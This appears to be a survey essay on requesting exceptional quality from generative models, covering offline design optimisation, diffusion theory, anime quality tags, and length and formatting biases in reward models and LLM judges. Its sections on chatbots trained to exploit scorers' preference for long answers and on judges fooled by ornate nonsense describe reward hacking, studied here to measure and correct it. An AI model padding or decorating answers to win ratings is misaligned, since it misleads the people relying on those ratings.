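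The best design exceeded the requested score on all six tasks. It closed about 95% of the gap between the best training example and the task maximum for the shorter DNA sequence and 90% for the Ant robot, but only 7% for the drug. Exaggerated signs of quality can't explain the robot results, because a simulator measured how the robots performed. The superconductor and drug results are less certain, because Design-Bench scores those designs with a model fitted to laboratory data, and the model can be wrong about unusual designs.

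Beating the best training example is also easier than it sounds. If the values of 256 generated designs were normally distributed around the requested value, the best would typically lie 2.8 standard deviations above it. For the shorter DNA sequence, the training data contained 32,898 of the 65,536 possible sequences. If the benchmark withheld the higher-scoring half, 256 sequences picked at random would almost certainly include one better than any in the training data. Seven of the eight methods in the comparison scored above 0.93 on this task, which suggests that it isn't very demanding.

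A test with noisy labels supports the same conclusion. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues added random errors to the superconductor values. When the errors were as large as the best value in the data, the best of 256 designs reached 79, compared with 74 in the training data. Errors that large should hide most of the information in the labels, so something other than the request must have produced much of that small gain. With accurate labels the result was 104, and the 25-point difference is better evidence that the labels matter. The model also did very poorly without guidance.

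In the same comparison, searches that relied on a learned scorer sometimes produced designs far worse than the best in the training data. On the Ant task, where the best training design scored 165, gradient ascent's best design scored only −55 and REINFORCE reached −132. On D'Kitty, REINFORCE reached −302, while the best training design scored 199. Conditioning with DDOM had the best average rank across the six tasks, but gradient ascent did better on the shorter DNA sequence and the drug.

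Even a simulator's scores need checking. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues left out a hopping-robot task because the values recorded in its dataset didn't match the ones they got by running the simulation.

### Asking for more than the best value

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues tested the effect of requesting higher values on a small problem with a known answer, the Branin function, which assigns a value to every point on a square. Their version has three equally high peaks at about −0.4. They trained a model on points spread evenly over the square, then asked it for points with a series of values. The average value of the points it generated closely matched the requested value up to the highest value in the data, and dipped slightly for requests above that.

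That dataset already contained points near the peaks, so no points existed that could satisfy a higher request. They therefore removed the best 10% of the points and trained the model again, so that better points existed than any in its training data. The model did find some of these better points, but it did best when the requested value equalled the highest value in its training data. Requesting a higher value gave worse results, both for the average point and for the best of 256.

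This experiment actually tests a label above the training range, and the results peaked and then declined mildly. I think it gives the fairest small-scale answer to what happens when someone asks for a 12, though a function of two numbers is very different from a picture. On the superconductor task, with 86 numbers per design, average values also followed the request up to about the highest value in the data and then tapered off, although higher requests still tended to bring higher values. Because of these results, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues requested the dataset maximum in their main tests.

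Later methods mostly change how the request works rather than just asking for a higher number. *Learning Design-Score Manifold to Guide Diffusion Models for Offline Optimization* (2025) trains a diffusion model to generate a design and its value together. Guidance can then move the value towards a preferred level while the design changes to match. The paper reports results beyond the training data. *Pareto-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Offline Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) sets targets for several goals at once, the design equivalent of combining top labels. It also uses guidance to strengthen the targets' effect.

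*End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) optimises the request itself. The method calculates how a small change in the condition given to the model would change the finished design, then adjusts the condition to improve the design's score from a learned scorer and minimise violations of physical rules. Hard constraints then enforce validity. This avoids guessing how much to ask for, but it again relies on a scorer that the search can exploit, and the constraints prevent only the kinds of bad design that someone thought to forbid.

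*Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes adapting a language model for design tasks with labelled examples, then using reinforcement learning to reward it for better designs. The model performed strongly on four Design-Bench tasks. As in the DDOM table, the reported number is the score of the best design in a batch, so we can infer little from it about the typical design or how much the request contributed.

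*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (September 2026) still lists requests for high values not seen in the data as a challenge for inverse methods.

### A bound on the shortfall

*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how far a model can fall short of a requested value, which the paper calls a reward. The setting resembles the use of LAION's aesthetic scores. People or instruments rate n₂ examples. Their ratings contain some normally distributed noise, so the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier don't arise. A scorer trained on these ratings labels a much larger set of n₁ examples, and a diffusion model learns from the labelled set. The user then requests a reward of *a*.

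Each example x consists of D numbers, but all real examples lie in a flat subspace with only d dimensions. For photographs, D would be the number of pixel values, and the subspace would be a crude stand-in for the arrangements of pixels that look like photographs. The true reward is

f(x) = g(x∥) − h(x⊥),

where x∥ is the part of x inside the subspace and x⊥ the part outside it. The function g rises in a straight line in one direction, and h is a penalty that grows with distance from the subspace. (The main text of the paper prints a plus sign before h. The appendix has the minus sign that the result needs.)

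Let P_a be the distribution that a perfect generator would produce for the request a, given the scorer's labels, and P̂_a the distribution that the trained model produces. With high probability,

a − E[f(x)] ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃,

where the average on the left is over the model's output and

E₁ = √Tr(Σ̂⁻¹ Σ_a) · O(√(d · log n₂ / n₂)),

E₂ = | E over P_a of g(x∥) − E over P̂_a of g(x∥) |,

E₃ = E over P̂_a of h(x⊥).

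E₁ is the loss in quality caused by an imperfect scorer. The matrix Σ̂ describes how the rated examples vary, with a small constant added for stability, and Σ_a describes how the examples that fit the request vary. The trace Tr is large when the request calls for examples unlike the rated ones, which the scorer has had little chance to learn about. When a is large, E₁ grows roughly in proportion to it. Ignoring the logarithm, four times as many ratings would halve E₁.

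E₂ is the generator's error inside the subspace. The output still looks like real data, but the model produces the wrong mixture of it, so the reward is lower than a perfect generator would achieve. In a special case, Yuan and colleagues show that their limit on E₂ grows in proportion to a when a is below d, and to the square of a above that. Doubling a very high request can therefore quadruple this part of the limit. Halving E₂ takes 64 times as many unrated examples.

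E₃ is the penalty for leaving the data's support, the region where real examples lie. The model learns that region from data with a slight error in direction, which matters more the larger the request. Suppose real examples lie along a line, the reward is the distance travelled along it, and the model has learned the line with a tilt of 3 degrees. A request for 10 leaves the model about 0.5 away from the true line, and a request for 36 leaves it 1.9 away. If the penalty is 5 times the square of the distance from the true line, a request for 10 gives a true reward of 8.6. The true reward peaks at about 18, for a request of 36, and returns to zero for a request of around 73.

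Quality rises and then falls here even with a perfect scorer, so the fall doesn't require a Goodhart effect. The penalty could represent damage as different as garish colour and meaningless pixels, so the theorem doesn't show whether the output becomes a caricature or breaks down.

The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the shortfall, so it doesn't prove that high requests must fail. A version for general neural networks is especially loose. With a 16-dimensional subspace, halving the part of the limit that depends on unrated data would take more than 8 billion times as much unrated data. The theorem is more useful for separating the sources of error than for predicting their size. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) later removed the separate scorer from the analysis, but the shortfall still depended on how different the requested examples were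 from the training data.

### Raising the target

Yuan and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation with D = 64 and d = 16, using 8,192 rated examples to train the scorer and 65,536 examples to train the generator. The penalty was 5 times the squared distance from the subspace. Real examples had an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so fewer than one in a million would reach even a target of 5.

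For low targets, the average true reward rose almost as much as the target did. At higher targets, it peaked and began to fall, while individual rewards varied more and dropped further below the target. The examples also moved further from the subspace and differed more from the training data, and Yuan and colleagues attributed the decline to these changes.

A linear reward should be easy to learn from this many ratings, so the poor results probably came more from the generator than from the scorer. The experiment separates these two sources of error, which is hard to do with pictures. Asking for too much made the result worse even though the goal was right and the scorer was probably close to right.

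They also tried rising targets with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the "true" reward, they took a network trained to recognise objects and replaced its last layer with random numbers. By chance, its scores seemed to be higher for colourful, vivid nature scenes than for dull or monochrome pictures. They used it to rate the small photographs in CIFAR-10, added noise, and trained a second network to predict the ratings. They used this second network to steer the image generator towards a target reward.

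In the main test by Yuan and colleagues, higher target rewards raised the predicted reward of the generated images but widened the gap between predicted and true reward. The targets were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Most were far beyond ordinary pictures, since the researchers counted a reward of 0.4 or more as high when choosing sample pictures. They generated 100 images for each target at each of five guidance levels, all from the prompt "A nice photo".

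In a separate set of pictures, Yuan and colleagues kept the random noise fixed and raised the target from 2 to 10. Pictures of a cat with a glass of water and of an astronaut on a horse became more colourful as they got worse. This looks like caricature, although the researchers judged the deterioration by eye.

The image test is limited because its true reward, which a computer can calculate exactly, is a random network's preference and not a measure of picture quality. Colour was much of what the user had asked for in this experiment, so a more colourful picture could score well on the exact measure even if it looked bad to anyone who saw it.

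The target also worked differently from a quality label. The image generator never received the number 16. At each step, the sampler pushed the picture in the direction

(a − predicted reward) · (gradient of the predicted reward) / σ²,

where 1/σ² is the guidance level. For a picture with a predicted reward of 0.4, raising the target from 1 to 16 makes the push 26 times as strong. The target therefore acted largely as a strength setting, and the damage may have come from pushing too hard. Feeding the same targets to a model trained with numerical labels would be a cleaner test of asking for a 12.

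### Proofs beyond the human record

In mathematics, AI systems can go beyond the human record, and a computer can verify that they have done so when the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Anthropic's Claude over several weeks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported that machine checks of all 175,187 files found no errors. Accounts of such results describe training, long searches and strict checking, rather than requests for exceptional quality. OpenAI trained a model to reason rigorously for many hours, and it solved more research problems as training went on. Anthropic described earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude tried 650 ideas without success. In a second attempt, Claude coordinated about 60 copies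 of itself, which checked one another's work, and raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. A staff member's repeated messages, such as "believe in yourself", may also have helped. Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get past its initial doubts, but the second attempt also involved far more work, so their effect is unclear. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI's prompt for that proof told the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved and to work for at least eight hours before giving up. Such instructions can make a model search for longer, whereas calling it a genius adds no working time. Most searches still fail. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given a model. These successes are good evidence that a request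 for unprecedented work can succeed when a capable model can search and check its answers, but weak evidence that such a request would produce a great novel, because no program can reject the failed drafts.

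## Quality tags in public image generators

No program can verify that a picture is good the way a proof checker can verify that a proof is correct, and few public image generators have a quality setting. People instead ask for quality in their prompts, using stock phrases. Early users of Stable Diffusion added "trending on artstation", after a website where professional artists show their work, along with "8K" or the name of an admired painter. Users of anime models write "masterpiece, best quality" or "score_9".

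Models learn the phrase "trending on artstation" from web captions, along with the look of the pictures it appeared beside. Nobody used it to grade those pictures. Models learn "masterpiece" partly from web captions too, where it is common, but the developers of many anime models also deliberately add it to their training captions as a quality label.

### How a picture becomes a "masterpiece"

Most of these developers start from Danbooru, a site where users have uploaded and tagged more than 8 million anime images. The simplest way to assign quality tags is to use the site's user votes. An earlier version of Animagine, a popular anime model, used "masterpiece" for pictures with a score above 150, "best quality" for 100 to 150, and so on down to "worst quality" for anything below −5. The next version switched to percentiles and reserved "masterpiece" for the top 5%.

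Raw votes favour some periods and some kinds of content. Park, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Illustrious*, found that the range of scores changed over time and between content ratings, which run from general to explicit, so they set the percentiles within a moving window. They tagged the top 8% "masterpiece" and the next 10% "best quality". If they applied this to all 7.5 million images used to train their first version, about 600,000 were tagged "masterpiece". They also kept most of the bad pictures so that the model could learn what those look like.

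AstraliteHeart (2024), the developer of Pony Diffusion, stopped using votes as quality labels. According to *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*, voters prefer explicit pictures and favourite characters regardless of quality, and a score of 100 may be exceptional on one site and average on another. AstraliteHeart used votes only to help choose about 20,000 varied pictures, spent weeks rating them by hand from 1 to 5, and then trained a scorer on the ratings to rank the rest of the collection. According to the model's official page, *Pony Diffusion V6*, the collection totalled about 2.6 million images, ranked by the developer's personal preferences.

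NovelAI, a commercial service, has separate tags for quality and aesthetics, which other developers combine. NovelAI's *Tagging* lists quality tags from "best quality" to "worst quality" and aesthetic tags from "very aesthetic" to "very displeasing", but does not explain how the company assigned them. An unofficial guide, *Image Generation*, reports that the quality tags are based on percentiles of a score.

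### The accidental label in Pony Diffusion

In earlier versions of Pony Diffusion, the best pictures had "score_9" in their captions. For version 6, AstraliteHeart wanted users to be able to ask for everything above a chosen level. The caption of a top picture therefore began with six tags, from "score_9" and "score_8_up" down to "score_4_up".

Every top picture had the same six tags in a row, so the model learned to connect good pictures with the whole string rather than with individual tags. So typing "score_9" alone has a much weaker effect than typing all six. AstraliteHeart compared this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. By the time anyone noticed the mistake, the three-month training run was more than half over, so it was not corrected.

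This model learned "score_9" as a fragment of a longer phrase, though a person would read it as a point on a scale. No picture in its training data was tagged "score_12", so there is no reason to expect that typing it would produce an image three points better than "score_9" does.

### What comes along with the tag

A quality tag also brings in whatever else the tagged pictures have in common. Suppose half the pictures in a collection are explicit and half are not, and both halves are equally well drawn. If 8% of the explicit pictures pass 150 votes but only 2% of the others do, then

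P(explicit | masterpiece) = P(explicit) · P(masterpiece | explicit) / P(masterpiece) = 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.05 = 0.8.

In this hypothetical case, typing "masterpiece" would raise the share of explicit pictures from 50% to 80% without any difference in quality. Animagine's developers warned users of the vote-based version that its top tags could produce explicit pictures for the same reason, and advised adding a tag for general audiences.

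Ranking explicit and non-explicit pictures separately removes that bias, but developers can only correct for what they have recorded. A site is more likely to record a picture's date and content rating than how glossy its shading is. If voters like glossy shading, the "masterpiece" tag will become associated with it.

Drawing styles also change over time. Cagliostro Research Lab's *Animagine XL 4.0* (2025) offers tags for individual years and shows the same character in the styles of 2007 and 2023. Any quality tag that favours recent pictures will shift the style in the same direction as a tag for a recent year.

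NovelAI's *Tutorial* on art styles explains that the aesthetic tags make images prettier but also push them towards a style that may clash with the prompt. It suggests weakening the tags or turning them off. NovelAI's *Add Quality Tags Toggle* warns that the standard tags may favour pictures of anime characters, so they may change an image's subject as well as its style.

Pony Diffusion may be especially prone to this because its developer removed artists' names from the training captions. A model trained with the names can associate a painter's style with the painter's name. Without them, it has to associate the style with something else in the caption, and for a highly rated painter the score tags are an obvious candidate. Park and colleagues argue on ethical grounds for keeping the names, even if the model's default style then looks dull.

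All of this can happen when the request is well within the training range, so a glossy "masterpiece" is not evidence of caricature. A better test is to compare the generated pictures with the training pictures that have the tag. If both are equally glossy, the model has faithfully reproduced the look associated with the tag, but if the generated pictures are glossier, something has exaggerated that look.

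### Stacking the tags

Ordinary use of these tags often goes beyond the training data, probably without users noticing. In Illustrious, "best quality" covers the 82nd to 92nd percentiles and "masterpiece" covers everything above. If each picture got only one of these tags, as the ranges suggest, the standard formula "masterpiece, best quality" never occurred in training. It is unclear what the second tag adds. Cagliostro Research Lab's sample pictures compare "masterpiece, best quality" with "low quality, worst quality", so they don't show the effect of each tag on its own.

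The recommended settings for *Animagine XL 4.0* put four quality-related tags in the prompt and terms such as "worst quality" and "low score" in the negative prompt, the text that guidance moves away from. At the recommended guidance scale of 5, the sampler multiplies the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts by five. Users can also increase the weight of individual tags to strengthen their effect on the model. NovelAI uses curly brackets for this, and its defaults for one model put them around both "best quality" and "amazing quality".

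The clearest warning from a developer about asking for too much quality concerns Anima, a recent anime model with two sets of quality tags, one based on human votes and the other on Pony's scorer. Its developers also offer a version trained further on only high-quality pictures, with no quality tags in the captions. They recommend leaving the score tags out of prompts for that version because its pictures are already good enough and the tags can push them into "slop territory", meaning the generic look of AI art. The effect they describe sounds like exaggerated signs of quality, but their advice is based on experience and they give no measurements.

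Users have argued about the same tags in the ordinary version. In the discussion thread *Potential selection bias in the dataset scoring pipeline (ai-generated tag behavior)*, VOIDER claimed that "score_9" makes Anima's pictures look more like those of Pony Diffusion V6. VOIDER also reported that two scorers, including Pony's, gave higher scores to pictures generated with the tag "ai-generated" than to comparable ones steered away from it. Anima's developer replied that the scorer had only labelled pictures already chosen for training, of which just 230 had the "ai-generated" tag. The score tags were also missing from the captions half the time, which makes them optional.

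VOIDER answered that leaving a tag out half the time could spread its look into the model's default style, since the model is then also trained on those pictures without the tag. This is plausible, but nobody in the thread tested it by training a version without score labels. Users got different results in their own tests. One moved away from "score_9" and got skin that looked less like plastic, but the hands and feet were as bad as before, and the user still preferred the original pictures. Another saw little effect.

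shiboishi, in *Pony scoring system concerns*, described a more awkward problem. High score tags overpower the style of a named artist, while lower ones give worse anatomy and composition. If that is right, users can't buy the skill without the style, because the scorer rated the two together. It is one user's opinion, although it's what one would expect from a label that measures everything at once.

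### A controlled comparison

Abud and colleagues compared their quality adapter with alternatives that included quality tags with extra weight and automatic prompt rewriting by a program called BeautifulPrompt. They applied both to Stable Diffusion XL and used GenEval to test how well the pictures followed the prompts. The paper doesn't list the tags.

| GenEval task (% correct) | Original prompt | With emphasised tags | Rewritten by BeautifulPrompt |
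|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 99.7 | 99.4 | 72.8 |
| Two objects | 73.7 | 71.2 | 18.9 |
| Counting | 43.8 | 43.1 | 9.4 |
| Colours | 88.3 | 87.2 | 35.9 |
| Position | 10.5 | 11.5 | 4.8 |
| Two objects, each in its own colour | 21.8 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 56.3 | 55.9 | 23.8 |

The tags hardly affected what the pictures showed, but they increased the output's distance from a large set of real photographs (FID) from 19.9 to 24.1. The distance from the tenth of those photographs that the scorers rated highest also rose, from 28.4 to 30.5. So the tags did not bring the output closer to good photography, though a loss of variety could produce the same numbers. Stable Diffusion XL is a general model, and the tags presumably worked through what it had learned from ordinary captions. An anime model trained with these tags as labels could respond much more strongly.

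BeautifulPrompt is a small language model that expands a plain description into an elaborate one. Cao, Wang and colleagues (*BeautifulPrompt*, 2023) trained it on 143,000 pairs of plain and "high-quality" prompts, which they had sorted partly by length and by the presence of certain tags. The high-quality prompts were about five times as long as the plain ones. In effect, the model first learned the markers of a quality prompt. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for prompts likely to get a high PickScore, which predicts people's preferences, and a high LAION aesthetic score.

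One of its rewrites takes "A majestic sailing ship", makes the ship massive, credits the picture to Greg Rutkowski and adds "stunning beautiful photography, unreal engine, 8K". Rutkowski is a fantasy painter and Unreal Engine is software for making video games, so the prompt describes the same picture as a painting, a photograph and a computer rendering. That description is contradictory, and the prompt makes sense only as a collection of phrases found near admired pictures.

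The program also did well on the measures Cao and colleagues used. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.50 to 6.52, PickScore rose slightly from 20.74 to 20.84, and ten human experts preferred the program's pictures to those of each alternative more than 57% of the time. The match between picture and original prompt, measured by CLIP, fell from 0.27 to 0.24. Cao and colleagues considered this a small loss and concluded that the program preserved the meaning well.

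The GenEval results cast doubt on that conclusion as a general claim, at least for prompts that specify exact objects. More than a quarter of the rewritten requests for a single object failed to produce it. Cao and colleagues used a different image model and looser prompts, where any sort of ship might satisfy the judges, so both results can be right. The GenEval results don't show whether exaggerated decoration or a different scene replaced the missing objects.

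Quality scores alone would not have revealed the damage, because in the study by Abud and colleagues, the largest average gain in those scores came from a combination of methods that included BeautifulPrompt.

### Making it "more"

The late-2023 game of repeatedly asking ChatGPT for "more", which tended to end with pictures set in outer space, illustrates exaggeration well but is weak evidence about quality. Players asked for a more serious Santa Claus, for example, and a cosmic Santa may meet that request. ChatGPT at the time wrote descriptions for a separate image model, DALL-E 3, so much of the escalation probably happened in the text, where each description had to outdo the last and ChatGPT soon ran out of things on Earth to describe. People also chose funny series to post, and nobody counted the ones that stopped escalating after a few requests.

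### What public pictures can show

Selection also affects developers' examples. A pair of sample pictures can show that a tag has an effect, but not how often it has that effect or what it makes worse. Sizigi's *A New Niji Style*, from the makers of an anime image model, points out that pictures alone can't show whether the model draws what people ask for, which is one part of quality. People looking at a gallery of beautiful pictures can't tell how many were supposed to show something else.

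Public pictures are also a poor record of what users requested. By default, NovelAI adds quality tags to every prompt without showing them in the user's text. In a comparison of NovelAI pictures with and without user-added quality tags, both groups may therefore have the default tags.

Quality tags also change meaning between versions. In NovelAI's first model, "masterpiece" was the top quality tag. The user guide *NovelAI Diffusion V3* reports that the company had removed it by the third model. It returned in version 4.5 as an aesthetic tag. A user who typed the same prompt into each model would have been asking for different things, and the models themselves had also changed.

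Developers still use such tags in 2026. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* calls version 4.5 its previous model, and the standard setting for version 5 adds "very aesthetic, masterpiece, no text" to prompts. *ChenkinNoob XL V0.5*, which describes another anime model, recommends starting with "masterpiece, best quality, newest" and ending the list of tags with "year 2026". The tags seem to have spread beyond anime. *Prompting for precision with Stability AI Image Services in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), a guide to a commercial service, includes "Masterpiece, best quality" in its example prompt for a realistic photo of a glass office cubicle in a garden. Some developers are moving away from quality tags. Besides the version of Anima that doesn't need them, at least one model built on Anima was trained on data without score tags.

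## How people and model judges respond to exaggerated markers

A picture or essay counts as a caricature only if someone can tell that its markers have grown stronger while its quality has not. A program can count words or measure saturation, but people, or a language model standing in for them, usually judge quality. If these judges respond to the markers themselves, the held-out curve in the two-curve test keeps rising and a caricature is mistaken for an improvement. Most scorers made this mistake with IQA-Adapter's over-stylised pictures. Researchers know most about length, probably because it is the easiest marker to count.

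### How much of the improvement was length

Chatbot developers often train a scorer on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use reinforcement learning to train a model to produce answers the scorer rates highly. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues asked how much of the resulting gain in ratings came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, sorted the answers into narrow length bands, and compared the scorer's ratings before and after training within each band, where any gain had to come from something other than length.

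They trained a second set of models without a scorer, rewarding them only for outputs close to a target length. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, then compared both sets with the starting models.

| Training data | Average tokens, before → after training with the scorer | Share of rating gain not due to length | Win rate, trained with the scorer | Win rate, trained on length alone |
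|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, human choices | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations, synthetic choices | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is unreliable because few answers had the same length before and after training. In a gentler training run, where the lengths overlapped more, the share was 15%.

The annotators' apparent preference for long answers can't fully explain the last column's results on web questions. The model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens there, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won just 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the length reward, combined with a penalty for straying from the starting model, taught the model to write more descriptive answers. Some of the extra length may therefore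 have been useful.

The scorers were the main source of the bias. On web questions, the scorer's ratings correlated with answer length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the training pairs so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. A scorer trained on the rebalanced pairs predicted people's choices 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%, when guessing would give 50%. The original scorer had apparently learned little about those choices except that people tended to pick the longer answer.

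### Taking length and formatting out of the score

AlpacaEval, a widely used chatbot test, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried to game the test simply by asking for more detail. They told the baseline model to answer "with as much detail as possible", and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

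Their correction fits the judge's choices with a formula of three parts:

P(win) = logistic(model + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + instruction).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first part measures the model's general strength, and the last measures how hard the request is. In the middle part, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the typical size of that difference, and φ is how strongly the judge favors longer answers. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. If φ were 1 and the answers were otherwise equal, an answer longer by σ would win 68% of the time and one longer by 2σ would win 72%. Setting the middle part to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length.

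With the correction for length, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Open models trained on preferences lost the most places, as one would expect if their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. The same correction halved the average gain from extrapolating a model's weights.

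The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a difference was modest (p = 0.07). AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar bias. GPT-4 Turbo's bias seems to have been stronger than that of Arena's voters, since removing the effect of length should not have brought the rankings closer together if the two biases had been equally strong.

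Arena's organisers then applied the same idea to the human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the statistical model behind the ranking: answer length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Controlling for them moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The newest version of ChatGPT-4o stayed in first place.

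Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of the next feature, lists. If the features are measured in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of otherwise even comparisons. That advantage is small in a single vote but large enough to change the ranking of models of similar strength.

LMSYS warns that these adjustments can't completely separate length from substance. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate, in which case correcting for length also discounts the gain in accuracy. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes later controls for emoji and emotional tone, which the site's organisers added after noticing that newer models were more expressive.

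### Newer model judges

Controlled pairs avoid hidden differences in substance. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In some pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, the answers had identical content, but one used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other. A judge without a preference gets 0, and one that always chooses the longer or formatted answer gets 1.

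| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the models chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. Two annotators are a small sample, but a gap of up to 40 percentage points is hard to explain by readability.

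Length bias now varies more between judges. With about 50 pairs, Claude's length bias of −0.12 is too small to establish a preference for brevity, but Claude clearly lacks the strong bias toward longer answers seen in Llama and Gemini Pro. All five judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they could detect when extra length was useful, even though three of them also rewarded padding.

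The effect of length on a model judge's score also depends on the task. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.15 between the two. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of specialised models, but the extra length did not earn them higher scores. Judges may rely less on style when a technical question gives them more concrete content to assess.

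A judge that can't easily tell whether an answer is right may rely on a marker of quality instead. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies models that judge answers about pictures and finds that they favour the more informative answer. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the 32% to 50%, accuracy fell to barely above chance. These results are close to the 68% and 50% that a judge would score if it ignored the picture and always chose the more informative answer.

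This is another example of extremal Goodhart, so a judge that rates ordinary answers well may still misjudge answers written to maximise a marker. *Style Outweighs Substance* also reports that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well chatbots had been trained.

### Ornate prose without sense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether model judges would keep rewarding exaggerated literary markers even when the text became nonsense. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), he began with three bare sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate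 them out of 10 for literary quality.

The models consistently rated nonsense above the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. They gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

Heilig's design is unusually direct because it deliberately adds the markers and removes the sense, so no separate measurement is needed to show that the text has one without the other. But the tests cover only one company's models and only fragments without a surrounding story. A judge asked to rate the "literary quality" of such a fragment might reasonably treat it as experimental poetry, where plain sense matters less.

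Publicity may also have affected the later tests. After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of the test phrases a "literary experiment" and suspected that someone at OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. The model could also have learned this from public discussion of the experiment. Either way, new phrases would give a more reliable result than old ones.

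Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who did not take part in the research, doubted that people are so different from model judges. Obscure writing does impress some human readers. A direct test would be to show people the same series of sentences and find where their ratings start to fall.

*What is Good?* (2026) reports an experiment in the opposite direction, which removed features from literary texts and measured how far a DeepSeek model's ratings fell. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the ratings only a little, while flattening the sentence structure lowered them more than any other single change. A second model showed the same pattern. This complicates the earlier result, because if grand words alone earned high marks, simplifying the vocabulary should have lowered the ratings more. However, the models may have recognised the source texts and kept their ratings high for that reason.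 The two experiments are also compatible, since a judge can reward ornament in a text that has little else but barely lower its rating when ornament is removed from a text with other strengths.

Model judges may be specifically weak at telling a fresh phrase from a senseless one. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compares model judges' scores for two properties of a text with human preferences. The novelty scores matched the preferences of both experts and crowd workers, but the scores for "pragmaticality", roughly whether an expression makes sense in its context, matched only those of crowd workers. The paper suggests that misidentified expressions may explain the difference. A judge that can detect that a phrase is unusual, but not that it is meaningless, would behave much like the models in Heilig's test.

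### The same prose before experts and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three chatbots and a group of trained writers to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Nobel laureates. This amounts to a request for exceptional writing. Twenty-eight people with a master's degree in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts in pairs, without knowing which came from a machine.

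Experts preferred the human excerpts for quality, choosing the AI version about 27% of the time, while general readers preferred the chatbots' excerpts, choosing them about 57% of the time. These percentages are calculated from the published odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. The experts also agreed with one another far more, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers, as a large group, therefore only slightly favored the AI excerpts, and they mostly disagreed with one another.

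Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. After this training, the experts chose the AI version 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. An automatic detector had recognised 97% of the earlier AI excerpts but only 3% of the new ones.

This second result rules out the simplest explanation of the first, that experts reject whatever a machine writes. The experts disliked something in the prompted prose that further training removed. Measurable features of style, chiefly cliché density, accounted for only 16% of the link between prose looking machine-made and experts voting against it. General readers had not minded these features, but their preference for the AI version grew after the features were removed.

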